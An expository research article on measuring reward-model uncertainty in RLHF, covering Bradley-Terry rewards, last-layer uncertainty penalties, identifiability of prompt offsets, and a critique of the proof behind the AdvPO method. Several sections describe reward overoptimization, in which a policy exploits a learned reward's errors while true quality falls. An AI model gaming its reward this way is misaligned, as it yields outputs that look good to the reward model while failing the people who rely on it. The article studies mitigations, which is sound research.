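# Measuring reward-model uncertainty over single responses or over differences between compared responses

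## Rewards learned from comparisons, and the penalty for uncertain ones

A reward model is a neural network that gives a language model's responses numerical scores, with higher scores for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training on text. People usually give this feedback by reading two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. From these choices, the reward model learns how much better one response is than another. Anyone who wants to discount its less reliable scores must therefore decide whether to measure reliability for one response at a time or for the difference between two.

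### From choices to a reward

A preference dataset is a list of triples, each with a prompt x, a chosen response and a rejected response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The rejected response tells the student to say he was busy, since professors have to deal with it. Preference datasets vary widely in size. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI's InstructGPT used comparisons on 33,000 prompts for its reward model, while the preference stage of Tülu 3, a later, fully open training recipe, used about a million pairs.

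The Bradley-Terry model connects these choices to rewards. It sets the probability that response 1 beats response 2 to

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by modeling a noisy judge, who sees each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula. The probability that the judge picks a given response is then 0.5 if the rewards are equal, 0.73 if that response's reward is higher by 1, and 0.88 if it is higher by 2.

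Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points and 2.13 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by 2 points. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 7 and 5 give the same loss as rewards of 2 and 0. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had to recentre their reward models before comparing them.

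The usual reward model is a language model with a new last step. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, for instance, took small pretrained models, removed the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a head with a single output. In the notation of Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the network reads prompt and response together and produces a last-layer vector e(x,y), the response embedding. A weight vector w, the linear head, turns this vector into the reward:

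r(x,y) = w·e(x,y).

Substituting this into the loss gives −log σ(w·d), where the difference vector d is the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If the embeddings are held fixed, fitting a reward model is ordinary logistic regression on difference vectors. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this case and note that in InstructGPT the embedding can keep changing during reward training.

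Scores built on the last layer share that simplification, since they measure uncertainty about w and take e(x,y) as given. Zhang and colleagues defend it by arguing that pretraining on large amounts of text yields general-purpose embeddings, whereas the head depends entirely on the preference data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models per task, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning seeds each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed on the outputs of a policy trained against one of them. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than models from the same run. This is evidence that part of the error comes from the embedding, and scores that measure only uncertainty about w cannot detect it.

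This discussion does not cover generative reward models, the subject of *S2J* (2025). These models take the prompt and both responses together as input and generate a written verdict, so they have no linear head whose weights could be uncertain.

### Training a policy, and overoptimization

The trained reward model then guides the policy, the language model that developers want to improve. The standard objective is to maximize

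E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, is a common way to pursue this objective. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the policy's weights alone: draw n responses, return the one with the highest reward. Its divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, so even 12,500 draws amount to only about 8.4 units.

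Both methods look for high rewards, and some high rewards are mistakes. Overoptimization begins at the point in training where the true reward starts to fall while the learned one keeps rising. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to stand in for the true reward and label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized against them and tracked the gold score. For best-of-n, the gold score followed k(a − bk), where k is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, so it rises, peaks at k = a/2b and then declines. In their experiments, the KL term acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

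More comparisons raise the peak gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, the square root of log M increases by only about 40 percent. The exact form of the growth is uncertain, because log M fits nearly as well for their smallest reward model, but growth in proportion to M fits badly in every setting they tried. They used labels from a model and optimized by sampling, and both may differ from practice with human raters.

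### Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty

If more comparisons help slowly and the KL term treats every departure from the starting model alike, one remedy is to discount the particular rewards that the data support poorly. The policy then trains on

r(x,y) − γ u(x,y),

where u is an uncertainty score and γ sets how cautious to be. The reason for subtracting, when errors may go either way, is selection. A policy that searches for high rewards will find the overestimates and pass over the underestimates, and large overestimates are likeliest where the data are thin.

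The first versions of the penalty for language models computed u from disagreement among reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed and subtracted a multiple of the variance of their rewards from the mean. With best-of-n sampling, the penalized reward showed no overoptimization, even when they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With PPO on those noisy labels, it also needed a small KL term, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which clearly reduced performance. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but the policy still exploited errors that every member shared. An ensemble also requires keeping several reward models in memory while the policy trains.

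A single standard reward model outputs a score with no error bar. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) suggests using the model's last layer to estimate uncertainty with less computation. If the uncertainty about that layer's weights w is Gaussian, so is the uncertainty about the reward, and computing it takes one pass through the network plus one matrix-vector product. The paper then derives a cautious reward equal to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, with β taken, for simplicity, from the KL term of the policy objective. Other penalties subtract the standard deviation. Both rank responses by uncertainty in the same order, but the variance penalizes the most uncertain ones much more heavily.

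### The score, from linear regression

The last-layer score comes from linear regression. Suppose that each observation is a number tᵢ = w·aᵢ plus noise, where aᵢ is a known vector. Collect the vectors in the matrix

A = λI + Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ,

where the ridge term λI, a small multiple of the identity, makes A invertible. The ridge estimate of w is A⁻¹ Σ tᵢaᵢ. Given Gaussian noise and a matching Gaussian prior on w, the remaining uncertainty about w has a covariance proportional to A⁻¹. For a query vector q, the vector whose predicted value q·w is in doubt, the standard deviation of the prediction is then proportional to

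u(q) = √(qᵀA⁻¹q).

This is the uncertainty score. Each observation along a direction adds to A in that direction and so shrinks A⁻¹ there. If the data consist of n observations of length 1, all along one axis, a unit query along that axis scores 1/√(λ + n).

In a two-dimensional example with λ = 1, 99 unit observations lie along the first axis and 3 along the second. Then A is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, and A⁻¹ has entries 0.01 and 0.25. The query (1, 0) scores 0.1 and the query (0, 1) scores 0.5. The score is proportional to the query's length in a given direction, so (2, 0) scores 0.2. Suppose the fitted head is w = (1, 1). Response 1 has the embedding (2, 0) and a reward of 2.0. Response 2 has the embedding (1, 1.2) and a reward of 2.2, of which 1.2 comes from the axis with three observations. Their scores are 0.20 and 0.61. With γ = 1, the penalized rewards are 1.80 and 1.59, so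 the penalty reverses the order of the two responses.

Preference data contain choices where regression has numbers, so the formula carries over only approximately. Under the Bradley-Terry model a comparison with win probability p carries information in proportion to p(1−p), at most a quarter, and the plain sum in A ignores this weight. A second route to the score avoids the Gaussian assumptions. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in a predicted reward is at most

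√((ŵ−w*)ᵀA(ŵ−w*)) · √(qᵀA⁻¹q),

where ŵ is the fitted head and w* the true one. The first factor is the same for every query, so the second ranks the queries by their worst possible error. As algebra this holds for any invertible matrix of the form above, whatever vectors went into it. It becomes a useful bound only if the data keep the first factor small for the particular A in use, and that is a fact about how the head was trained.

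### Where the choice of unit enters

Applying the score to a reward model requires choosing which vectors go into the data matrix A and which vector to use as the query q. A represents what the training data cover, and the score measures uncertainty about whatever q represents.

The single-response matrix M sums e eᵀ over every chosen and rejected response, and the difference matrix S sums d dᵀ over the pairs. The same data can produce very different entries in the two matrices. For example, a pair with embeddings (5, 1) and (5, 0) adds 50 to the first diagonal entry of M and nothing to that of S, because the two responses have the same first coordinate.

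The query can likewise be a single response embedding or that embedding minus a baseline, which can be the embedding of another response or an average over several. If we leave the data matrix A and the rewards unchanged in the example above and subtract the baseline (1, 1) from both responses, response 1 becomes (1, −1) and scores 0.51, while response 2 becomes (0, 0.2) and scores 0.10. The penalized rewards are then 1.49 and 2.10, so response 2 is ahead again.

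Discussions of what to measure uncertainty over sometimes list three candidates: the embedding of a single response, a joint encoding of prompt and response, and the difference between two compared responses. The first two would differ if a model embedded the response without its prompt, since the answer "yes" would then have the same vector whatever the question. Current reward models with a linear head read the prompt and response as one text, so the e(x,y) used in the single-response score is already a joint encoding. The remaining disagreement is over whether to subtract, and it arises separately for the matrix and for the query. Zhu and colleagues build the matrix from differences. Zhang and colleagues, in their method AdvPO, build it from single responses but subtract reference responses in the query. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) similarly starts its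 penalty from the representation of a single response, with a covariance matrix taken from the supervised fine-tuned model, and then introduces a reference vector into the penalty without changing the matrix.

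## Finding out which parts of the reward the comparisons determine

Some changes to a reward function leave every choice probability in a dataset the same, so no number of labels can rule them out. When annotators always compare two responses to the same prompt, every prompt has at least one such change.

### The prompt offset

Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and add it to the reward, so that r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x). Then

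r′(x,y₁) − r′(x,y₂) = r(x,y₁) + c(x) − r(x,y₂) − c(x) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, so adding c(x), the prompt offset, doesn't change it. Suppose two replies to the student's question about the late assignment have rewards of 2 and 0, and two poems written for another prompt have rewards of 3 and 1. The better response wins with probability 0.88 in both cases. Adding 10 to both replies' rewards leaves both probabilities at 0.88, although both replies now outscore both poems. A reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt separately, which leaves 33,000 constants undetermined in a dataset with 33,000 prompts, like InstructGPT's.

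Unlimited same-prompt comparisons determine the reward up to one offset per prompt. If we know the probability p that the judge prefers one response to another, for every pair of responses to a prompt, then log(p/(1−p)) is the difference in their rewards, and fixing one response's reward fixes all the others. This relies on the judge's errors following the logistic form. A judge who never erred would pick the better response whether its reward was higher by 0.1 or by 10, so the comparisons would reveal only the order. The model in *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts, which constrain the difference between the two prompts' offsets.

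### When the ambiguity is harmless

A reward function is partially identifiable if other reward functions fit the data equally well even with infinite data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for whether this ambiguity matters. Let f map a reward function to the data it would generate, and let g map it to the result we want. The ambiguity is harmless if, for any two reward functions R and R′, f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R).

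Best-of-n sampling passes this test for prompt offsets, because adding c(x) to the rewards of all n candidates does not change which one has the highest reward. The standard policy objective also passes, because the offset adds the same amount for every policy, namely the average of c(x) over the prompts. Rejecting every response with a reward below 1 fails the test, and so does comparing rewards across prompts to find the ones a policy answers worst. An uncertainty penalty needs the same check, because a score for a single response can include uncertainty about the offset, which is irrelevant to choosing among responses to one prompt.

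Skalse and colleagues work with agents that move through a series of states and collect a reward at each step. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation this way, with the prompt as the starting state, each new token as an action, and the text with that token appended as the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories leave two ambiguities in the reward. One is potential shaping, which (leaving out discounting) adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step, for some function Φ that is zero in terminal states. Over a complete response to a prompt x, these terms sum to −Φ(x). Their theorem also covers comparisons between trajectories with different starting states, so it requires Φ to have the same value at all starting states. If annotators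 compare only responses to the same prompt, Φ(x) can vary from prompt to prompt, and −Φ(x) is the prompt offset.

The other ambiguity is that transitions the agent can never reach may have any reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that when a reward is learned in one environment and used in another with very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new environment depends mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm. A reward model is in much the same position when the policy starts to write kinds of responses that no annotator has compared.

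These results also assume that people judge by total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose instead that people judge by regret, the amount by which behavior falls short of the best possible. They prove that judgments by total reward may fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies when the choices contain no noise, when trajectories from the same state can differ in length, or when each segment is a single step. They also show that the two models are equivalent for segments that start in the same state, have deterministic transitions and end in terminal states. Complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions. The regret of a response is then V(x) − r(x,y), where V(x) is the highest reward available for that prompt. Since V(x) depends only on the prompt, the two models differ by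 a prompt offset, and choices between responses to the same prompt cannot distinguish them.

### How much one comparison adds

Infinite data settle only what is knowable in principle. For a finite dataset and a linear head, the Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood of the labels falls as the head moves away from its best value. For one comparison with p = σ(w·d), the log-likelihood is log σ(w·d). Its first derivative with respect to w is (1−p)d and its second derivative is −p(1−p)ddᵀ. Changing the sign and summing over the pairs gives

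I(w) = Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ.

Shen and colleagues obtain the same matrix by treating the problem as logistic regression on embedding differences. With enough data, the fitted head is approximately Gaussian around the true one, with covariance I⁻¹.

The information about a unit direction v in the embedding space is

vᵀIv = Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)(v·dᵢ)².

This is the coverage of v, which measures how strongly the data constrain the reward along v. Every weight p(1−p) is positive, so the coverage is zero only if v is orthogonal to every difference vector. Moving the head along such a v changes no choice probability in the dataset. These directions form the null space of Σ ddᵀ. The ridge term in S replaces their zero eigenvalues with λ, so a unit query in the null space always scores 1/√λ. The developer sets this score by choosing λ, and more comparisons of the same kind will not reduce it.

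A bias term creates a null direction because its coordinate equals 1 in every embedding and therefore 0 in every difference vector. This is why Shen and colleagues leave the bias term out of their reward models. Small datasets create many more null directions. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, 1,000 comparisons leave at least 3,096 dimensions uncovered. For a query vector q, the data determine q·w only if q is a linear combination of difference vectors.

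Suppose two pairs of replies to the student differ equally in formality. The replies in the first pair are evenly matched overall, but in the second pair one reply also contains bad advice and loses 95 percent of the time. The weight p(1−p) is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.0475 for the second, so it takes a little over five pairs like the second to provide as much information about formality as the first. The second pair provides less because the bad advice largely determines which reply is chosen.

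Uneven pairs can be more informative than even ones about the scale of the reward, because a wider reward gap also lengthens the difference vector along the direction of the reward. For a gap of δ reward units, the information about the scale is δ²p(1−p), which is 0.20 at δ = 1, peaks at 0.44 near δ = 2.4, where p is about 0.92, and falls to 0.17 at δ = 5. A pair of responses with identical embeddings has p = 0.5 but adds no information. Shen and colleagues use the weighted matrix to select pairs for annotators, balancing the size of the difference against the evenness of the choice.

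The difference matrix S leaves the weights out. If every p lies between 0.05 and 0.95, the true standard deviation in any direction is between 2 and 4.6 times the one computed from the unweighted sum, so ignoring the weights can distort the comparison of two directions by a factor of at most 2.3. Very obvious pairs make the distortion worse. At p = 0.999 the weight is 0.001, and S counts such a pair 250 times too heavily relative to an even one. However, computing the weights requires taking p from the fitted model, and if that model is overconfident, the weighted sum will understate the information in the data.

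### The part of the head that training leaves alone

A trained reward model still outputs rewards along directions without coverage, and they come from the head's initial value. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, write out the gradient for a head w on fixed embeddings with a penalty λ‖w‖². In the notation used here, the direction in which training moves the head is the average of

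(1−p)d, minus 2λw.

Without the penalty, every step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of difference vectors to w. If v is orthogonal to all the difference vectors, v·w stays equal to v·w₀, where w₀ is the initial head.

For example, if all the difference vectors lie along the first axis of a two-dimensional embedding and the head starts at (0, 0.3), training might move it to (1.2, 0.3). Two new responses that have the same first coordinate but are 4 apart in the second then differ in reward by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the model predicts that one beats the other 77 percent of the time. That prediction comes entirely from the random starting value of 0.3. If the head started at zero, the model would predict a tie, which no comparison supports either.

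Weight decay shrinks the frozen component, often very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step removes one millionth of it, and 99 percent is left after 10,000 steps. Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its steps can leave the span of the difference vectors and move the component even though no comparison constrains where it ends up. If the network below the head also trains, the difference vectors change from step to step, and so do the frozen directions. In an ensemble with fixed embeddings and different initial heads, the members keep their initial disagreement in any component that training doesn't move, including disagreement about prompt offsets.

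### Four answers and two comparisons

The simplest case gives every answer a coordinate of its own. Take four answers to one prompt, A, B, C and D, and let annotators compare A with B and C with D. The difference vectors are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and Σ ddᵀ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, in which answers are points and comparisons are lines between them:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
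| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) span the null space. Moving along the first raises all four rewards equally, which is the harmless prompt offset. Moving along the second raises A and B relative to C and D, which can change which answer wins a best-of-four selection. The data cannot determine this second shift, however many times annotators repeat the two comparisons.

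Comparing A with C adds the difference vector (1, 0, −1, 0). The diagonal entries for A and C rise to 2, and the two entries that link them become −1. The dot product of (1, 0, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1) is 2, so (1, 1, −1, −1) is no longer in the null space. The new eigenvalues are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, and only the prompt offset remains undetermined. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) states the general rule that the all-ones vector is always in the null space and the model is identifiable only if comparisons connect all the items.

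A single label from that comparison is still not enough for an estimate. If the annotator picks A, the likelihood keeps rising as A's lead over C grows, so no finite lead maximizes it. According to *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021), a maximum-likelihood estimate exists only if the graph of wins is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. In the chain B–A–C–D, each item must therefore beat each of its neighbors at least once. A ridge term makes the estimate finite without these wins, but the size of the term then largely determines the estimate.

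Connected graphs can also leave some differences poorly measured. With 100 comparisons of each neighboring pair and probabilities near one half, the standard error of the reward gap is 0.20 between neighbors A and C, and 0.35 between B and D, which are three links apart. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows how the estimation error depends on the Laplacian and uses this to recommend which pairs to compare. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) analyzes a long chain of n items in which annotators compare only items up to about W places apart. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian is then of order W²/n³, so doubling n with the same W divides it by eight.

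A reward model embeds all responses in the same space, so comparisons from other prompts can help determine the reward gap between responses A and C, even if nobody compared the two. The comparisons determine this gap if the embedding of A minus that of C is a linear combination of the embedding differences between compared responses anywhere in the dataset. That inference depends on one linear head being right for all the prompts involved.

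### What responses in real datasets differ in

Luo and colleagues analysed about 550,000 preference pairs, using embeddings of 2,048 dimensions for one model and 4,096 for another. With over a hundred pairs per dimension, accidental variation makes exact null directions unlikely, apart from constant coordinates. It is therefore more useful to measure how small the smallest eigenvalues are than to look for zeros.

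Comparisons often constrain the reward poorly in some directions because features of responses occur together. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that alternatives usually differ in many ways at once, which makes it unclear what drove a choice. Suppose that length and the use of lists each have a mean squared difference of 1 within pairs, with a correlation of 0.9. The matrix of average products then has an eigenvalue of 1.9 in the direction where both features increase and 0.1 in the direction where one increases and the other decreases. The data therefore constrain the reward for long responses with lists far better than the reward for long responses without them, and the uncertainty scores for the two directions differ by a factor of √19, or about 4.4. A policy that begins to write long, unbroken paragraphs moves in the poorly covered direction, even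 though both length and formatting vary widely in the dataset.

The differences a dataset contains depend largely on how developers produce the responses. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, call these differences measurable preferences and distinguish them from the preferences that annotators express in their labels. If every pair contains two secular responses or two traditional ones, the dataset cannot show which outlook annotators prefer. To find the differences in seven preference datasets, they subtracted the text embeddings of paired responses and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. This network learned 32 features and represented each difference with an average of four of them.

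Two of these, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled responses independently from 21 language models at high temperature, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four responses with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in content, such as whether they discuss the environment or social justice. Some features also differ within pairs much more often than others. Responses differ in Markdown formatting in 45 percent of the pairs from LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers, and in substantive information about abortion in 4 percent of PRISM's pairs.

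The features miss some of what annotators respond to. On average, a logistic regression on them predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance, while a fine-tuned reward model reached 0.766. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applies sparse autoencoders to six datasets, also attributes much of the preference signal to a short list of 5 to 10 concepts. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, and embedded the responses without their prompts, using a general text-embedding model. A reward model's last layer may spread its variation differently, so these findings suggest where to look for gaps in S but don't give its eigenvalues.

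Luo and colleagues come closer to examining the spectrum of S by running a principal component analysis on the embedding differences of two existing reward models. They tested each of the 100 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as a reward head, allowing for either sign. For the smaller model, built on Gemma-2B, the top eigenvector scored 0.735 on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 0.733 for a head trained on the same data. For the larger model, built on Llama 3 8B, the scores were 0.869 and 0.862. Part of this agreement is expected, because reward training had already shaped both networks to separate chosen responses from rejected ones.

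Directions with smaller eigenvalues also contained preferences. In the smaller model, the tenth eigenvector reached an accuracy of 0.964 on a set of comparisons about humor, where the trained head scored 0.690. Selecting the best of 100 heads on a category with just over 80 examples inflates the best score, but 100 heads that guessed at random would produce a best score of only about 0.65, even if each took whichever sign scored better. Some of the smaller gains in other categories may still be luck. Most of the strong heads were among the top 40, and adding heads beyond 100 brought little further improvement. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the last components contain noise or subtle preferences. Discarding every direction outside the top few as noise would be a mistake, but their results don't support trusting rewards along the last few thousand.

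The absolute size of the differences is harder to interpret. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that neuron activations on chosen and rejected responses in small reward models had a root-mean-square difference of 0.0026 for helpfulness models and 0.0082 for harmlessness models. It concluded that mostly the same neurons process both kinds of response. But without the typical size of the activations, we can't tell whether these differences are proportionally small. Multiplying a coordinate of the embedding by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves every reward unchanged but multiplies that coordinate's contribution to S by 100. An eigenvalue can therefore be interpreted only relative to the ridge term and the size of the queries.

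Good coverage does not guarantee a correct reward. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, which Movva and colleagues trace to prompts where sustainability was irrelevant. A reward model could learn a precise penalty from these pairs and apply it even to questions about the environment. Pooling datasets can also combine contradictory preferences. Reddit users favored flippant jokes, while annotators for HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, disliked them. S does not depend on which response was chosen, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves ddᵀ unchanged. Contradictory choices therefore add to S exactly as consistent ones do.

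### Reading the spectrum of S

The following procedure finds the directions that the comparisons leave open and picks out those that matter for a given policy.

1. Run the finished reward model over the preference data, save the last-layer embeddings and sum ddᵀ over the pairs, without the ridge term. For 4,096 dimensions the matrix takes about 134 megabytes in double precision. Do not subtract the mean difference vector, as a standard principal component analysis would. That removes the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, about which the data do carry information.

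2. Compute the eigenvalues s₁, s₂, … and eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …. Each eigenvalue is the sum of (v·d)² over all pairs. If the code divides the sum by the number of pairs, multiply the eigenvalues back before comparing them with a ridge term meant for the sum.

3. Count the eigenvalues that are zero up to rounding error. More zeros than the number of pairs can explain point to constant coordinates or to duplicated comparisons. Rankings need care here: four ranked answers yield six pairs but only three independent difference vectors.

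4. Compare the rest with λ. Where s is below λ, the ridge term contributes more to the score than the data do. The sum of s/(s+λ) gives the effective number of directions that the data determine. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, with 99 and 3 observations and λ = 1, it is 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74.

5. Sample pairs of responses to the same prompts from the policy, and compute the root mean square t of their differences along each eigenvector. If t is close to zero, the policy's responses to a prompt do not differ in that direction, and even a complete lack of coverage there affects only prompt offsets. Otherwise, the standard error of a typical reward gap is about t/√(0.25s) when the choices are nearly even, and larger when they are lopsided. With t = 1, an eigenvalue of 400 gives 0.1 and an eigenvalue of 4 gives 1.0, enough to turn a tie into a predicted win rate of 73 percent.

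6. Repeat the calculation on random halves of the prompts. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can rotate freely between the halves, so compare the subspace that they span and not the individual vectors. An eigenvalue that collapses in one half probably depends on a few unusual pairs.

7. For the directions with the largest standard errors, read the policy's responses at both extremes, together with the training pairs that differ most along the same direction. If the policy's responses differ in whether they cite sources and the training pairs differ in length, the reward for citing sources is an extrapolation from the reward for length, and annotators should compare responses that differ in their sources but not in their length.

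## Scoring a response by the embeddings of single responses

One way to judge whether the preference data support a response's reward is to measure how closely the response's embedding resembles those in the data. Zhang and colleagues do this in AdvPO and offer a theorem to justify it, but their proof relies on a step that holds only if annotators rate every response separately. When annotators compare responses instead, the uncertainty score can be low for a feature that appears in thousands of responses but never differs within a pair.

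### The score and its claimed guarantee

AdvPO uses the single-response matrix

M = λI + Σ (e_c e_cᵀ + e_r e_rᵀ),

where e_c and e_r are the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response in a pair, and the sum runs over all pairs. The score of a new response, u_M(x,y), is the uncertainty score √(qᵀA⁻¹q) with A = M and q = e(x,y).

The developer computes M⁻¹ once, before policy training starts. With D-dimensional embeddings, scoring each new response then takes on the order of D² multiplications. For D = 4,096 that is about 17 million, while a reward model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications for every token it processes. The score therefore adds almost no computation, whereas using an ensemble of three such models triples the computation needed for a reward.

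According to the theorem, the following holds with probability 1 − δ:

|r*(x,y) − r(x,y)| ≤ b · u_M(x,y) + constant,

where r* is the true reward and b depends on the dataset and on δ. The theorem assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite. This kernel measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for another. In the infinite-width limit, training moves each parameter so little that the output is nearly linear in the parameters. The true reward is then w*·e(x,y) plus a remainder from the layers below the head.

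Zhang and colleagues bound the remainder by a constant and drop it when they compare responses. If the remainder is large, ranking responses by u_M does little to identify which rewards are wrong. The bound also assumes that the lower layers start from random Gaussian weights, although their reward models start from a pretrained language model. They defend the wide-network assumptions by citing earlier work that used similar ones successfully to study the fine-tuning of language models.

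The theorem doesn't give a usable value for b, so Zhang and colleagues try 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b². They keep the value that stabilizes the uncertainty late in training and yields the highest reward on validation prompts.

AdvPO applies the score to the policy as a whole. It trains the policy against the least favorable head among all those that satisfy

(w − ŵ)ᵀ M (w − ŵ) ≤ b²,

where ŵ is the fitted head. Let g be the policy's average embedding, from which AdvPO also subtracts the average embedding of some reference responses. The lowest value of g·w within this region is g·ŵ − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). The penalty on the average is never larger than the average of the penalties on separate responses. For example, if half of the policy's responses have the embedding (1, 1) and half have (1, −1), the average is (1, 0), and the second coordinate drops out. Zhang and colleagues prove this inequality and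 conclude that AdvPO is less conservative than subtracting uncertainty response by response. Both versions depend on M, so both need the region around ŵ to be a fair picture of what the labels leave open.

### A step that needs a rating for every response

The Cauchy-Schwarz bound on the error of a reward is the product of u_M, which depends on the response, and √((ŵ−w*)ᵀM(ŵ−w*)), which doesn't. To complete their proof, Zhang and colleagues must show that the second factor is at most b. They take the crucial step from *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017).

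A contextual bandit is a problem in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and observes the result of that option only. A news site, for instance, shows each visitor one article and records whether the visitor clicks. Each article shown has a feature vector a and its own outcome, and in the logistic case the probability of a click is σ(w*·a). Li and colleagues define

G(w) = Σ [σ(w·a) − σ(w*·a)] a.

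By the mean value theorem, G(ŵ) − G(w*) = F(ŵ − w*), where

F = Σ σ′(w̄·a) aaᵀ

for some w̄ between ŵ and w*. This matrix is the curvature, and it measures how fast the predictions change as the head moves. If the slope σ′ is always at least κ > 0, then vᵀFv ≥ κ vᵀVv for every vector v, where V = Σ aaᵀ. Since G(w*) = 0, it follows that

(ŵ−w*)ᵀV(ŵ−w*) ≤ G(ŵ)ᵀV⁻¹G(ŵ) / κ².

The right-hand side depends only on the noise in the clicks, for which Li and colleagues have a bound.

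Zhang and colleagues put M in place of V. The following check of that substitution is original and does not come from a published critique. Their G sums over both responses in each pair, multiplying each embedding by the change in that response's predicted probability of winning. For the chosen response the change is σ(w·d) − σ(w*·d). The two probabilities in a pair add up to 1, so the change for the rejected response is the same number with the opposite sign. Therefore

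G(w) = Σ [σ(w·d) − σ(w*·d)] (e_c − e_r) = Σ [σ(w·d) − σ(w*·d)] d,

and the curvature is

F = Σ σ′(w̄·d) ddᵀ.

The borrowed step requires vᵀFv ≥ κ vᵀMv for every v. If the two responses in every pair have the same component along some direction v, then v·d is always zero. The left-hand side is then zero, while the right-hand side is κ times λ + Σ(v·e)², where the sum runs over all individual responses, so no positive κ satisfies the inequality. Li and colleagues assume κ > 0, whereas Zhang and colleagues require only κ ≥ 0, although their bound divides by κ².

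*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the version that Zhang, Ton and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2024, contains the same proof. Adding weight decay to the training loss would not usefully repair the proof. A penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² adds λI to the curvature, so along v the inequality holds for κ up to λ/(λ + Σ(v·e)²). That limit shrinks in proportion to the number of responses containing the feature, and the error bound loosens accordingly.

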